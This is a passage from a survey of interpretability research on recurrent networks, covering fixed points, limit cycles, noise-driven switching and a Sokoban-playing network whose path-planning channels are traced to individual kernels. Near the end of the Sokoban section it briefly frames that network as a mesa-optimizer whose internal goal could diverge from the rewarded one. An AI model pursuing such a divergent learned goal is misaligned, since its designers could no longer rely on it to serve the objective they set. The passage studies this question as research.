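If motifs are reusable parts, a network that already has the right ones should learn a new task quickly. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on other tasks, froze all the weights, and then trained only the rule input for MemoryAnti. In a network of 256 units, this changed 256 weights and left the 65,536 recurrent weights fixed, so the network could not forget its earlier tasks.

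| Earlier training | Relevant motifs already learned | Learning of MemoryAnti |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 other tasks | response away, memory | fast |
| DelayAnti and MemoryPro | response away, memory | about as fast |
| DelayPro and MemoryPro | memory only | much slower and more variable |
| None | none | very slow or unsuccessful |

In the second row, two well-chosen tasks helped about as much as fourteen, so the benefit came from having the right motifs. Networks in the third row eventually learned to respond away from the stimulus through the rule input alone, by forming a new motif for the stimulus period and reusing the old memory. Tasks with unusual requirements benefited less. For example, networks learned to match two identical directions less well through the rule input alone than when all their weights could change.

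*Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference* (2025) builds this idea into a model from the start. Each module performs one reusable computation, and the model infers from a few examples how a new task combines these computations.

Driscoll and colleagues suggest that networks share motifs because the tasks themselves share steps. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, prove a related result for networks that answer many yes-or-no questions about one noisy stimulus. Each question asks whether a hidden point x lies on one side of a line, c·x > b. An ideal network gives the probability Y that the answer is yes, and for c of length 1 that probability reveals how far its best estimate μ lies from the line:

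c·μ − b = (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(Y)

Here σ is the noise level, t is the number of observations, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Suppose σ/√t is 0.1 and the questions are whether x₁ and x₂ are positive. Answers of 0.84 and 0.31 imply that μ is about (0.1, −0.05). Any network that answers both questions ideally must therefore contain the estimate, which it can also use to answer any other question about the same point. The trained networks of Vafidis and colleagues stored it in a two-dimensional continuous attractor. The theorem gives a good reason for tasks to share a memory, but it covers questions answered simultaneously and does not explain how a rule input selects one motif after another.

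### Recovering MemoryPro from activity

All of these analyses used the network's weights, which nobody has for a brain. *JEDI*, published in March 2026, tried to recover the fixed points of a MemoryPro network from its activity alone. It gives each stretch of activity a vector of numbers, c, and a second network turns c into low-rank recurrent weights W(c). The resulting model is

τ dr/dt = −r + W(c) tanh(r) + noise

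Training adjusts both the vectors and the second network until the model reproduces the recorded activity. The test data were 2,880 trials covering 36 directions and the four task periods, and the fit explained 94% of the variance. The vectors formed a separate ring for each period, ordered by direction. The inferred fixed points also resembled those of the original network, with a central point for the context and a ring of points for different directions.

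The test shows that activity can contain enough information to recover the rough arrangement of fixed points, but the researchers compared the two sets of fixed points only by eye. Each trial also had its own vector, so it could have its own weights. In the original memory period, one set of weights and one input produce the whole ring. If the model has a different weight matrix for each direction, plotting their fixed points together can give a ring even if no single matrix has one.

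Brain recordings are even harder to analyze. The researchers applied JEDI to recordings of 117 neurons in monkey motor cortex over 160 trials and found stable fixed points near the ends of the reaching movements, grouped by direction. They had no known fixed points to compare these with. Unrecorded neurons also send input to the recorded ones, but the model has no external input, so its recurrent weights have to account for their influence. For example, a unit with no recurrent connections that receives a constant input of 1 settles at 1, but a model without inputs could reproduce this only by giving the unit feedback.

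Even complete recordings of normal activity can leave the mechanism open. Hazelden gives an example with two linear systems, for which one can choose these numbers:

x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + k y(t)

y(t+1) = 0.8 y(t)

The eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.8 whether k is 0 or 0.5. If y starts at 0, it stays there, and x follows the same path in both systems. Adding 1 to y has no effect on x when k is 0, but when k is 0.5 it raises x by 0.5 after one step and by 0.85 after two. Likewise, testing whether the monkey's brain has the attractors inferred with JEDI would require disturbing the neurons and checking whether their activity returns.

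## Cycles and noise-driven dynamics (2023 to 2026)

A network can store information or produce an orderly output without its state coming to rest. Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave generator, for example, kept circling its fixed point. Researchers have since found trained networks that store information by following a loop, and others that work only while noise drives them.

### Why minimising speed misses a cycle

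A single unit is enough to show the problem:

z(t+1) = 0.5 z(t) − 2 max(z(t), 0) + 1

For positive z the update is −1.5z + 1, and otherwise it is 0.5z + 1. The only fixed point is 0.4, where the slope is −1.5, so nearby states move away from it. From almost any starting value, the unit ends up alternating between 0.857 and −0.286. This 2-cycle is stable because two steps multiply a small displacement by −1.5 × 0.5 = −0.75.

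The unit's squared step is 1.31 at both points of the cycle, so the unit never slows down there. An optimiser that starts from either point and reduces the squared step will end at the state 0.4, which is not on the cycle.

Each point of the cycle is a fixed point of the two-step update, f(f(z)). An analyst could search for fixed points of the k-step update instead, but would not know k in advance.

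### Searching region by region

Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, introduced an algorithm called SCYFI (Searcher for Cycles and Fixed points). It works on networks of the form

z(t+1) = A z(t) + W max(z(t), 0) + h

where A is diagonal. As in other ReLU networks, each combination of positive and non-positive units has its own linear region, with a matrix M. For a 2-cycle with one point in region 1 and the other in region 2, the first point must be

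z = (I − M₂M₁)⁻¹ (M₂ + I) h

In the one-unit example, M₁ = −1.5, M₂ = 0.5 and h = 1, which gives 1.5/1.75 = 0.857. Longer cycles have a similar formula. The difficulty is choosing the regions, which SCYFI does as follows:

1. Choose a cycle length k and guess a region at random for each of the k points.
2. Solve the linear equations for the points.
3. Check whether each point lies in its guessed region. If all of them do, and the cycle is new, record it.
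4. If not, replace the guess with the regions where the points actually fell, and solve again.
5. After a set number of failures, start again from a new random guess.

Suppose the program looks for a fixed point of the one-unit network and guesses that z is negative. Solving z = 0.5z + 1 gives z = 2, which is positive. The program switches to the positive region and gets z = 0.4, which is positive, as that region requires.

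Step 4 saves most of the computation. With N units, there are 2^(Nk) ways to assign regions to k points, but in two-unit networks the number of assignments SCYFI tried before finding a cycle grew only about linearly with k. Eisenmann and colleagues also trained a network on the recorded membrane voltage of a rodent neuron. In this network, which had 2²⁰ regions, SCYFI found a stable cycle of 39 steps that reproduced the neuron's spikes. An exhaustive search for a cycle of that length would have to cover 2⁷⁸⁰ assignments.

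They also used the algorithm to explain sudden jumps in the training error. In one case, a bifurcation sent the simulated voltage towards minus infinity, and the network lost what it had learned. They proved that the training gradient becomes infinite at this kind of bifurcation.

SCYFI gives exact solutions but cannot guarantee that it has found all of them. It also finds only cycles that repeat after a whole number of steps, so it misses oscillations that follow a closed loop without ever landing on the same point twice.

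### A memory stored as a phase

A limit cycle can store an item in its timing. In *Trained recurrent neural networks develop phase-locked limit cycles*, Pals, Macke and Barak (2024) gave networks a reference rhythm and briefly presented stimulus a or b. Each network then had to produce its own oscillation, in phase with the reference after a and in the opposite phase after b. They trained the networks with a reference taken from electrical recordings in rats' brains, then replaced it with a sine wave for the analysis.

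The main network had 512 units and rank-two recurrent weights, so its dynamics reduced to two variables, κ₁ and κ₂, plus the phase θ of the reference. After either stimulus, the state followed almost the same loop in the plane of κ₁ and κ₂. Its position on that loop at a given phase of the reference encoded the remembered stimulus.

To test whether these loops were attractors, Pals and colleagues recorded the network's state once per reference cycle. The rule that takes each recorded state to the next is a Poincaré map, and a fixed point of this map corresponds to a limit cycle of the network. The map had two stable fixed points, one for each memory. Fixed-point analysis therefore works here if the analyst compares states one full period apart instead of one time step apart.

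They then reduced the network to two phases, θ for the reference and φ for the network's own oscillation:

dθ/dt = ω

dφ/dt = ω + g(φ, θ)

The coupling function g speeds up or slows down the network's oscillation. A simple choice that stores two memories is g = −sin(2(φ − θ)). The phase difference ψ = φ − θ then follows dψ/dt = −sin(2ψ), which has stable points at 0 and 180 degrees and unstable ones at 90 and 270:

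| Time | ψ, starting at 60° | ψ, starting at 120° |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60° | 120° |
| 1 | 13° | 167° |
| 2 | 2° | 178° |

Both phases keep advancing, but their difference settles, which is what phase-locking means.

A stimulus can switch the memory by adding a term such as −3 sin(ψ), which makes 180 degrees unstable. If the difference starts at 170 degrees and the stimulus lasts two time units, the difference falls to about 40 degrees, then drifts to 0 after the stimulus ends. In the trained network, a sufficiently strong stimulus also destabilised the other memory's cycle, leaving only the cycle that matched the stimulus.

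Locking also requires the two rhythms to have similar natural frequencies. If the network's own rhythm is faster by 0.5, the stable phase differences move to 15 and 195 degrees, and both memories survive. If it is faster by 1.2, the coupling is too weak to keep the rhythms locked, and the memory is lost. Pals and colleagues mapped these limits in the trained network and predict that a slow reference rhythm can support the memory only if its amplitude is also low.

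Some of their networks solved the task by changing the units' average activity instead of their timing. Which solution a network learned depended on its initial weights and the training setup, and the researchers sometimes added a penalty on average activity to steer training towards phase codes. The work therefore explains how a network can store a phase, but gives no reason to expect that most networks would.

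In *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023), some networks kept a running sum as a phase, or position along a limit cycle. A given number shifted the phase by nearly the same amount whenever it arrived. Modulo 3, for example, a 1 could advance the phase by a third of a cycle and a 2 by two thirds, so 1 + 2 would return it to the phase for 0.

### When training produces cycles

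These tasks involve oscillations or repeating values, but cycles also appear in networks trained on tasks without rhythm. *Slow manifolds within network dynamics encode working memory efficiently and robustly* reported in 2021 that networks trained on a working-memory task could use stable fixed points, limit cycles or both. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) trained more than 35,000 networks to find out what determines which of these a network uses. Each network received one of two cues and, after a delay, responded on the matching output.

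| Training condition | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Short delay, low learning rate | slow points |
| Longer delay or higher learning rate | limit cycle |
| Delay too long for the learning rate | no solution |
| Required silence after the response | limit cycle, when training succeeds |

Two small models help explain this pattern. In the first, dx/dt = x² + r, the state takes about π/√r time units to pass a slow point, or ghost, at x = 0. In the second, the state goes round a cycle at r turns per time unit and responds after half a turn, at time 1/(2r). A delay of 100 units requires r ≈ 0.00099 in the first model and r = 0.005 in the second. If a training step lowers r by 0.001 in each model, the cycle's delay grows to 125. In the slow-point model, r becomes negative, a stable fixed point appears, and a state that starts below it never responds.

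The slow-point solution needs smaller training steps than the cycle solution, and the gap widens as the delay grows. Kurtkaya and colleagues calculate that the highest usable learning rate falls as the fourth to fifth power of the delay for slow points, but only as the second to third power for cycles. In the trained networks, the measured power was about 2.4 without the silent period and 1.57 with it. The second value is below both predicted ranges, so the small models explain the order of the regimes better than their exact boundaries.

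The mechanism can also change during training. One network first formed a line of slow points, which gradually curved and became a limit cycle. The two solutions can produce the same sequence of activity within a trial. An experimenter can distinguish them by letting the network run past the end of the trial, when the slow-point network settles and the limit-cycle network repeats its response.

In *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics*, a 2025 study of a timing task, limit cycles were prominent only in networks that had gone through a preliminary "shaping" stage. Turning the cue on replaced the cycle with a strong fixed point, so a search done only with the cue on would have missed the cycle.

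### Discrete states without attractors

A hidden Markov model generates a sequence from a finite set of states that an observer cannot see. At each step, it changes state or stays in the same one with fixed probabilities, and emits a symbol with probabilities that depend on the state. Neuroscientists use these models to divide natural behaviour into segments.

Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, asked how a network with a continuous state could imitate the discrete states of a hidden Markov model. Their simplest hidden Markov model has two states and switches with probability 0.05 per step, so it stays in each state for 20 steps on average. The first state emits symbol 1 with probability 0.99, the second emits symbol 3 with probability 0.99, and both otherwise emit symbol 2.

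The network follows

h(t) = ReLU(W h(t−1) + V x(t))

where x(t) is fresh Gaussian noise at every step. A readout turns h into probabilities for the three symbols, from which the program samples one. Since the target is random, there is no single correct sequence to copy. The training algorithm instead compares a batch of generated sequences with a batch from the Markov model. It looks for the pairing of the two batches with the smallest total distance, allows each sequence to be shared among several partners, and adjusts the weights to reduce that distance.

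The trained networks matched the models in how often each symbol appeared, how likely one symbol was to follow another, and how often the output changed. A network that switched exactly every 20 steps could match on all three measures, even though the time between switches in the Markov model varies widely. Comparing whole sequences is a better test of this timing, and the networks came close to the models on that comparison too.

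When Torre and colleagues removed the noise, every trajectory converged to the same fixed point, rather than to a separate attractor for each hidden state as in the flip-flop networks. With noise, the network's state moved around a closed loop in one direction. The noise pushed it outwards and the recurrent weights pulled it back.

The equation has no constant term, so doubling every noise input doubles every hidden state and the size of the loop. The radius should therefore grow in proportion to the noise's standard deviation, although Torre and colleagues say it grows linearly with the variance.

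### How noise starts a transition

The state does not go round the loop at a steady speed. Torre and colleagues divided the loop into zones by the average number of steps until the most likely symbol changed:

| Zone | Steps until the change | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Slow region | more than 8 | the state lingers and mostly emits one symbol |
| Kick zone | 2 to 8 | a few directions become unstable |
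| Transition | fewer than 2 | the state moves quickly to the other slow region |

They then ran 30 copies of the network from the same state with different noise. When that state was in a slow region, the copies spread out, and some left while others stayed. When it was in a transition, the copies remained close together. Noise therefore determines when the state leaves a slow region, and the recurrent weights determine where it goes.

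In the two-state network, the departure depends on six "kick neurons", three for each direction. Their summed input is well below zero in the slow region before their transition, so the ReLU keeps them silent, but it is close to zero in the kick zone. For example, noise of ±0.2 leaves a neuron silent if its input is −0.6 but can turn it on at −0.1. The three neurons for each direction excite one another and inhibit the opposing three, which helps to complete the transition.

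Two larger populations, totaling about 70 neurons, accumulate the noise. Each excites its own members and one group of kick neurons, and inhibits the other population and the other group. As one population becomes more active than the other, it brings the kick neurons it excites closer to their threshold.

Torre and colleagues tested this circuit by intervening on it. Silencing the kick neurons or removing the noise input to the population that drives them trapped the state in its slow region. Doubling either one carried the state past the opposite slow region. The same manipulations of neurons outside the noise-accumulating populations left the switching intact. This is strong evidence for the circuit in that network, because two different ways of blocking the proposed cause had the same effect.

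Networks trained on more complicated Markov models reused the arrangement. For three fully connected states, the network formed three loops, each linking two slow regions. For a chain of up to five states, it kept a single loop with no extra slow regions and changed the angle of the readout to produce the intermediate probabilities. Counting slow regions would therefore underestimate the number of states in the Markov model. All the Markov models were small and symmetric, with at most three symbols, and natural behaviour may require a different mechanism.

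### Four rhythms and several mechanisms

*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes 20 networks of 100 units each, trained to switch between four frequency bands, from 4–7 Hz to 30–50 Hz, after brief pulses. Training adjusted each unit's time constant as well as the weights. The training score depended only on how much of the power in the units' average activity fell within the requested band.

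The networks could switch rhythms by using different units. Slow rhythms involved most of the network, while fast ones mainly involved units with short time constants. The networks could also shift the units' average activity, which changed their gains and thus the frequency. In one network, the unstable fixed points for the two fastest rhythms had eigenvalues corresponding to 27.7 and 34.4 Hz, and the network oscillated at 26.6 and 32.0 Hz, respectively.

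In the third way, individual units kept the old rhythm, but it cancelled out in their average. If one unit follows sin(ωt) and another follows −sin(ωt), both oscillate but their average is always zero. In one network, the 8–13 Hz oscillation of individual units roughly doubled in strength after the switch to 14–29 Hz, yet it vanished from the output. For this switch, 13 of the 20 networks kept the old oscillation in their units and 7 suppressed it.

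A silencing test confirmed that the high-frequency rhythms depend on the fast units. Holding the fastest 10% of units at their average activity eliminated both rhythms, while doing the same to the slowest 10% preserved a median of 96% of the power in the fastest band. Removing slow units completely did more damage than holding them at their average, because their average activity helps set the frequency even when their oscillations are unnecessary.

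### What a fixed-point search would have found

A search for fixed points alone would have given a very incomplete account of these networks:

| Network | What the search would find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model of a spiking neuron | fixed points | the 39-step cycle that produces the spikes |
| Phase-coded memory | no fixed point while the reference runs | both memories |
| Delayed response by a two-variable cycle | at least one fixed point inside the loop | the motion that times the response |
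| Emulated hidden Markov model | one stable fixed point | the loop, its slow regions and the switching |
| Rhythm switching | unstable fixed points near the right frequencies | rhythms that cancel in the output |

The result for the hidden Markov networks would be the most misleading. These networks always run with noise when they perform their task, but the result would correctly describe how they behave without it. An analyst could reasonably conclude from this result that each network has only one state and forgets everything.

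## The planning algorithm in a network that plays Sokoban (2019 to 2025)

Most of the tasks described so far ended in a single response, but a level of the puzzle game Sokoban takes dozens of moves. An agent walks around a grid of walls and floor squares and has to push every box onto a target. It cannot pull boxes, so one wrong move, such as pushing a box into a corner that isn't a target, can make the level unsolvable.

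In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a recurrent network that solved 99% of ordinary Sokoban test levels. Later researchers investigated whether this kind of network plans its moves, and then traced much of its method to individual weights.

### A network laid out like the board

The network's name, DRC(3,3), stands for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM with three layers and three repetitions. It plays Sokoban levels of 10 by 10 squares, including a border of walls, with four boxes and four targets.

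The hidden state of each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a map with one number per square of the board. The weights form 3 by 3 grids called kernels, which compute a square's new value from the old values of that square and its eight neighbours. The same kernels apply at every square, so a rule for moving a box down works anywhere on the board.

Each layer updates its cell state c with forget and input gates, as in the text-processing LSTMs, and another gate scales tanh(c) to give the layer's output h. Kernels compute the gates and the proposed new values from the encoded board, the output of the layer below and the layer's own previous output.

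The three layers run three times for each move, and each run is called a tick. A signal can therefore pass through nine layers before the agent moves. An ordinary kernel carries information only one square at a time, but a separate pooling step gives every square a summary of the whole board. After the last tick, a small feedforward network maps the top layer's output to a direction.

Guez and colleagues trained the network by model-free reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to high reward more likely. The network had no built-in copy of the game's rules and no component designed to simulate future positions, so any planning it does must have been learned and encoded in its ordinary weights.

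### Extra time before the first move

Guez and colleagues looked for planning in the network's behaviour. They expected a planner to handle unfamiliar situations, learn from little data and benefit from extra time. The network did all three. For example, its performance was only 3.5% lower on levels with seven boxes than on the four-box levels it had seen in training.

They tested the effect of extra computing time by holding the agent still at the start of a level while the network kept processing the same board. This raised the solve rate by about 5% on medium-difficulty levels, which a weaker network had failed to solve in ten attempts. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3) and found a similar gain, with six extra "thinking steps" raising its solve rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points,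 from 76.6%. On levels that the network could solve only with the extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early when it didn't have them.

The agent also sometimes walked in a small circle without touching a box, even though each move reduced its reward by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that circling gave the network time to compute. Six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original path for at least the next 30 moves in at least 60% of levels.

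These results show that the network does useful computation before it acts, but not what it computes. A collection of rules of thumb might also need several steps to spread information across the board.

### Reading the plan with probes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan inside another DRC(3,3) network. They trained two kinds of linear probe to answer a question about each square:

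- From which direction will the agent next step onto this square, if at all?
- In which direction will the agent next push a box off this square, if at all?

The answers depend on what the agent does later in the level, and probes predicted them far better from the hidden state than from the board itself. A probe needed only the 32 hidden-state numbers at the square in question, and adding those of the eight neighbouring squares barely helped. The network therefore stores information about a future move at the square where the move will happen.

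The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when plotted over the whole board. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, the predictions improved over the 15 extra ticks, which may explain why the agent benefits from extra time.

To test whether these representations affect behaviour, they designed levels with a short route and a long one. A probe has one vector of weights for each possible answer. The researchers added the vector for "never" at squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added vectors from untrained probes:

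| Layer | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: untrained probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors clearly contain directional information, although the control results varied widely between untrained probes. The levels were also handmade and offered the agent two simple alternatives.

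Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test in 2024 on standard levels that require long plans. They changed the hidden state h by the smallest amount that would raise a probe's score to a chosen value α:

h′ = h + p max(0, α − h·p)/|p|²

where p is the probe's weight vector. For example, if p = (2, 0), h = (1, 3) and α = 10, the score h·p rises from 2 to 10 and h becomes (5, 3). The second number stays the same because the probe does not use it.

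Changing the box probe's output changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. Some failures were attempts to push a box into a position it could never leave. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without such a deadlock, the rate rose to 82.5%. For the agent probe, the rates were 7.1% and 20.7%, although it predicted future moves fairly well. The box probe may have had the stronger effect because a box's route determines much of the agent's route.

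### Channels that hold the path

A probe combines many channels, including some that merely correlate with the plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, instead inspected all 96 channels of the 2024 network one by one:

| Group | Channels | What they represent |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | the direction in which a box will leave a square |
| Agent movement | 10 | the direction in which the agent will leave a square |
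| Combined path | 29 | future moves in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | the agent's next move |
| Entities | 8 | targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | unknown |

The first three groups are the path channels. A box-down channel is strongly active at every square from which the agent will push a box down. (Some channels use negative numbers for this, but this explanation treats them as positive for simplicity.) A long route needs no extra memory, because each of its squares stores only the direction of the next push.

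The network uses short-term and long-term channels to handle two boxes that have to cross the same square in different directions. Short-term channels represent roughly the next ten moves, and long-term channels represent moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. If one box will leave a square to the right and another will later leave it downwards, the short-term right channel suppresses the short-term down channel at that square. The later push stays in a long-term channel. After the first push, the suppression ends and the long-term channel activates the short-term down channel.

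The network also has to keep its plan from one move to the next, and it does so mostly by feeding its output h back through the kernels at each tick. Replacing h with its average at the start of every move left the network unable to solve any level. An LSTM can also retain old values in its cell state, as the quotation cell of Karpathy and colleagues may have done, but averaging the cell state in the same way lowered this network's solve rate by only 21%.

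### Two routes to one target

Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated the algorithm on a level with two equally good routes. A simplified version of the level has a box at row 1, column 1 and a target at row 3, column 3, with open floor between them. The agent can push the box down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice.

The encoder's kernels detect the box and the target and start a path at each end. Extension kernels then lengthen the paths. For a straight path downwards, the new value at row r and column c includes

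a · down(r−1, c) + b · down(r+1, c)

where a and b are positive weights. The first term extends the path forwards. If the plan includes pushing a box down from the square above, the box will arrive here and can continue down. The second term extends the path backwards, from the square below. Other kernels handle turns by carrying activity from one direction's channel to another's, so a path that arrives from above can continue to the right.

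In the simplified level, the two routes grow as follows, with squares given as (row, column):

| Stage | Down, then right | Right, then down |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the box | down at (1,1) | right at (1,1) |
| Start at the target | right at (3,2) | down at (2,3) |
| Extend forwards | down at (2,1) | right at (1,2) |
| Extend backwards | right at (3,1) | down at (1,3) |

Each route is now complete. On the first route, the push down from (2,1) takes the box to (3,1), where the right channel is already active. But the box's own square has both the down and right channels active.

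The short-term channels settle this conflict by inhibiting one another. Each direction reinforces itself and suppresses the others at the same square, so a small advantage grows. The following weights are invented, but they show the effect:

down(new) = 1.5 down − 0.5 right

right(new) = 1.4 right − 0.5 down

If values cannot go below 0 or above 1, a tie at 0.5 develops like this:

| Update | Down | Right |
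|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

"Down" wins because it reinforces itself slightly more strongly, and the trained network breaks the tie the same way. In the researchers' level, both routes were visible by the second tick of the first step, and the box's square had settled by the third tick of the second step. Without inhibition, both values in the invented example reach 1. Similarly, both routes stayed active in the trained network when Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero.

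The network then turns the box's route into moves for the agent. To push a box down, the agent must stand above it, so one kernel copies the box-down path into an agent-down channel, shifted up by one square. The agent channels also extend their own paths, which lead the agent to the box. Four next-action channels pick out the move at the agent's current square, and another four spread it over the whole board, where the final layers read it. After the move, the encoder detects the new positions and cancels the part of the plan the agent has just carried out.

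### Backing out of a dead end

The simplified level has no obstacles. In a larger level of 20 by 20 squares, a path growing backwards from the target reached a fork where it could continue straight up or turn. The kernels that extend a path straight are stronger than those that turn it, so the path went up until it met a wall, turned, and met another wall.

At the second wall, the box-right channel became strongly negative. The extension kernels carry negative values as well as positive ones, so the negative activity spread back along the path and weakened it. This allowed the other branch at the fork to become active and eventually join the path growing from the box.

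Taufeeque and colleagues tested this explanation by making the negative values near the wall positive. The network then kept the failed path and planned a route through the wall. They repeated the intervention in 512 levels, at places where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activity. Making that activity positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers attribute the lower figure to other functions of negative activity in short-term channels, such as the competition between directions. This is plausible, but they did not separate those cases, so the evidence for backtracking is much stronger in the long-term channels.

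### Testing the labels

If the path channels hold the plan, the network should depend more on their memory than on the other channels' memory. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the stored values in a group of channels at each step with the values the network would have computed from the previous board alone, starting from an empty hidden state. The channels could still respond to a recent board but lost anything accumulated over earlier steps.

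| Channels without long-term memory | Drop in solve rate on medium levels |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| All 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The comparison between the two groups of 37 channels is the most informative because the groups are the same size. It supports the claim that the plan is mainly in the path channels. But the other channels still matter, and some of the unlabelled ones seem important in harder levels.

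Taufeeque and colleagues also changed the channels according to their labels, to make the agent take a different action from the one it would have taken:

| What they changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% |
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe from 2024 | 82.5% |
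| Agent probe from 2024 | 20.7% |

The near-perfect scores for the next-action channels are weak evidence of planning, since these channels feed almost directly into the output. The box channels' 86.3% is better evidence because they are further from the output. The agent channels scored lower because they control the action only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included both kinds of move. The gap between the channels and the agent probe also shows how much a probe can underestimate a representation's effect on behaviour.

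### Larger boards and other training runs

An explanation in terms of weights should help researchers repair the network when it fails. The original network solved the 20 by 20 level with the dead end but failed on the 30 by 30 and 40 by 40 versions, where the path faded after 10 to 15 squares. The final layers accept only 10 by 10 boards, so for larger ones Taufeeque and colleagues used a small linear readout that had matched the original choice of move 77.9% of the time.

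If each extension passes on 85% of the previous square's value, only about 9% remains after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the factor to 1.02, and the path no longer fades. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that read the hidden state by a constant, and the network solved the level at 40 by 40. They give the constant as 1.4 in the main text but 1.2 in the appendix. The value 1.2 is more likely to be correct, since the appendix also shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4.

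The repair supports the idea that fading paths caused the failure. It is less specific evidence for the role of the extension kernels, because the researchers scaled all the kernels that read the hidden state, and scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well.

They also examined four networks trained from other random seeds. An automatic method found short-term and long-term path channels in all four, though it reproduced the manual labels only moderately well. All four had similar extension kernels on average, and most showed the same competition between directions. The main features are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, although all five networks had the same architecture and learned the same game.

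### What the account leaves out

Taufeeque and colleagues say that they have only "partially" reverse-engineered the network. They cannot explain the 21 unlabelled channels or what determines when the network switches from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. The known kernels also do not explain why paths tend to grow towards nearby boxes and targets instead of in every possible direction.

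The extension pattern is clear in the average over many channels, but most individual kernels between box-down channels do not show it. The average may capture what the kernels do together, or it may hide other functions. A complete explanation would have to account for these deviations and predict the network's mistakes as well as its successes.

### Is it search?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. They concluded that the network had a plan and, with low confidence, that it did not search. They found no probe that could read a plan's value and no evidence that the network represented several plans at once. Levels that needed more thinking steps also did not require more work from A*, a standard search algorithm.

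Bush and colleagues concluded that their network used something like a parallel search, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some examples, the decoded plan switched from a direct but blocked route to a longer one. In others, it reassigned boxes to different targets. They interpreted these changes as evidence that the network evaluates its plans. But a network could also revise a plan through local corrections, without predicting and comparing the outcomes of two complete plans.

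The 2025 analysis supplied part of the missing evidence by identifying two routes active at the same time and a mechanism that selects one of them. Taufeeque and colleagues now compare the activity in the path channels to a value function, which estimates how much reward an action will lead to. They also compare the extension kernels to a transition model, which predicts the result of an action.

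One of their experiments shows that the first comparison is loose. They built a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, and set the starting hidden state so that each route was missing only its last two squares. The network chose the longer route, even though its six extra squares would reduce the reward by at least 0.6 points. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter route two, the network chose the shorter one. Normally the shorter route connects first, so the network appears to prefer short routes without representing their length.

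The network also handles each box separately instead of representing complete future positions of the board. A search program can check whether pushing one box along its best route would block another. The known mechanism selects among routes for a single box, and nobody has shown whether or how the network compares complete solutions for all four boxes. The network therefore searches in the loose sense of extending alternatives and discarding some of them, but there is limited evidence that it meets the stricter definition from 2024.

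Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as an example of a mesa-optimizer, an AI safety term that Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal optimisation. Such a system's goal could differ from the one its designers rewarded. In this network, the difference is a harmless failure to count the penalty for extra moves. Whether this failure shows that the network has its own goal depends on whether one accepts the strength of a path as a measure of value.

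## How much of a very small network can be explained (2026)

Taufeeque and colleagues could not explain 21 of the 96 channels in their Sokoban network. Researchers have also failed to explain much smaller networks completely. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical AI safety research, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of RNNs and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on four families of simple tasks. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

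ARC has spent the most time on RNNs that read a sequence of numbers and must name the position of the second-largest one. Their equations are

h(t+1) = ReLU(W h(t) + v x(t))

scores = U h(n)

where n is the length of the sequence. The readout U gives each position a score, and the highest score is the network's answer. With d hidden units there are d input weights, d² recurrent weights and nd output weights. ARC measures accuracy on numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.

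| Units | Sequence length | Parameters | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of a hand-built version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 units |

### An explanation as an estimate

ARC treats an explanation of a trained network as a "mechanistic estimate", meaning an estimate of the network's performance deduced from its weights. A very crude one is that a network choosing among ten positions will be right 10% of the time. A better estimate uses more of the network's structure.

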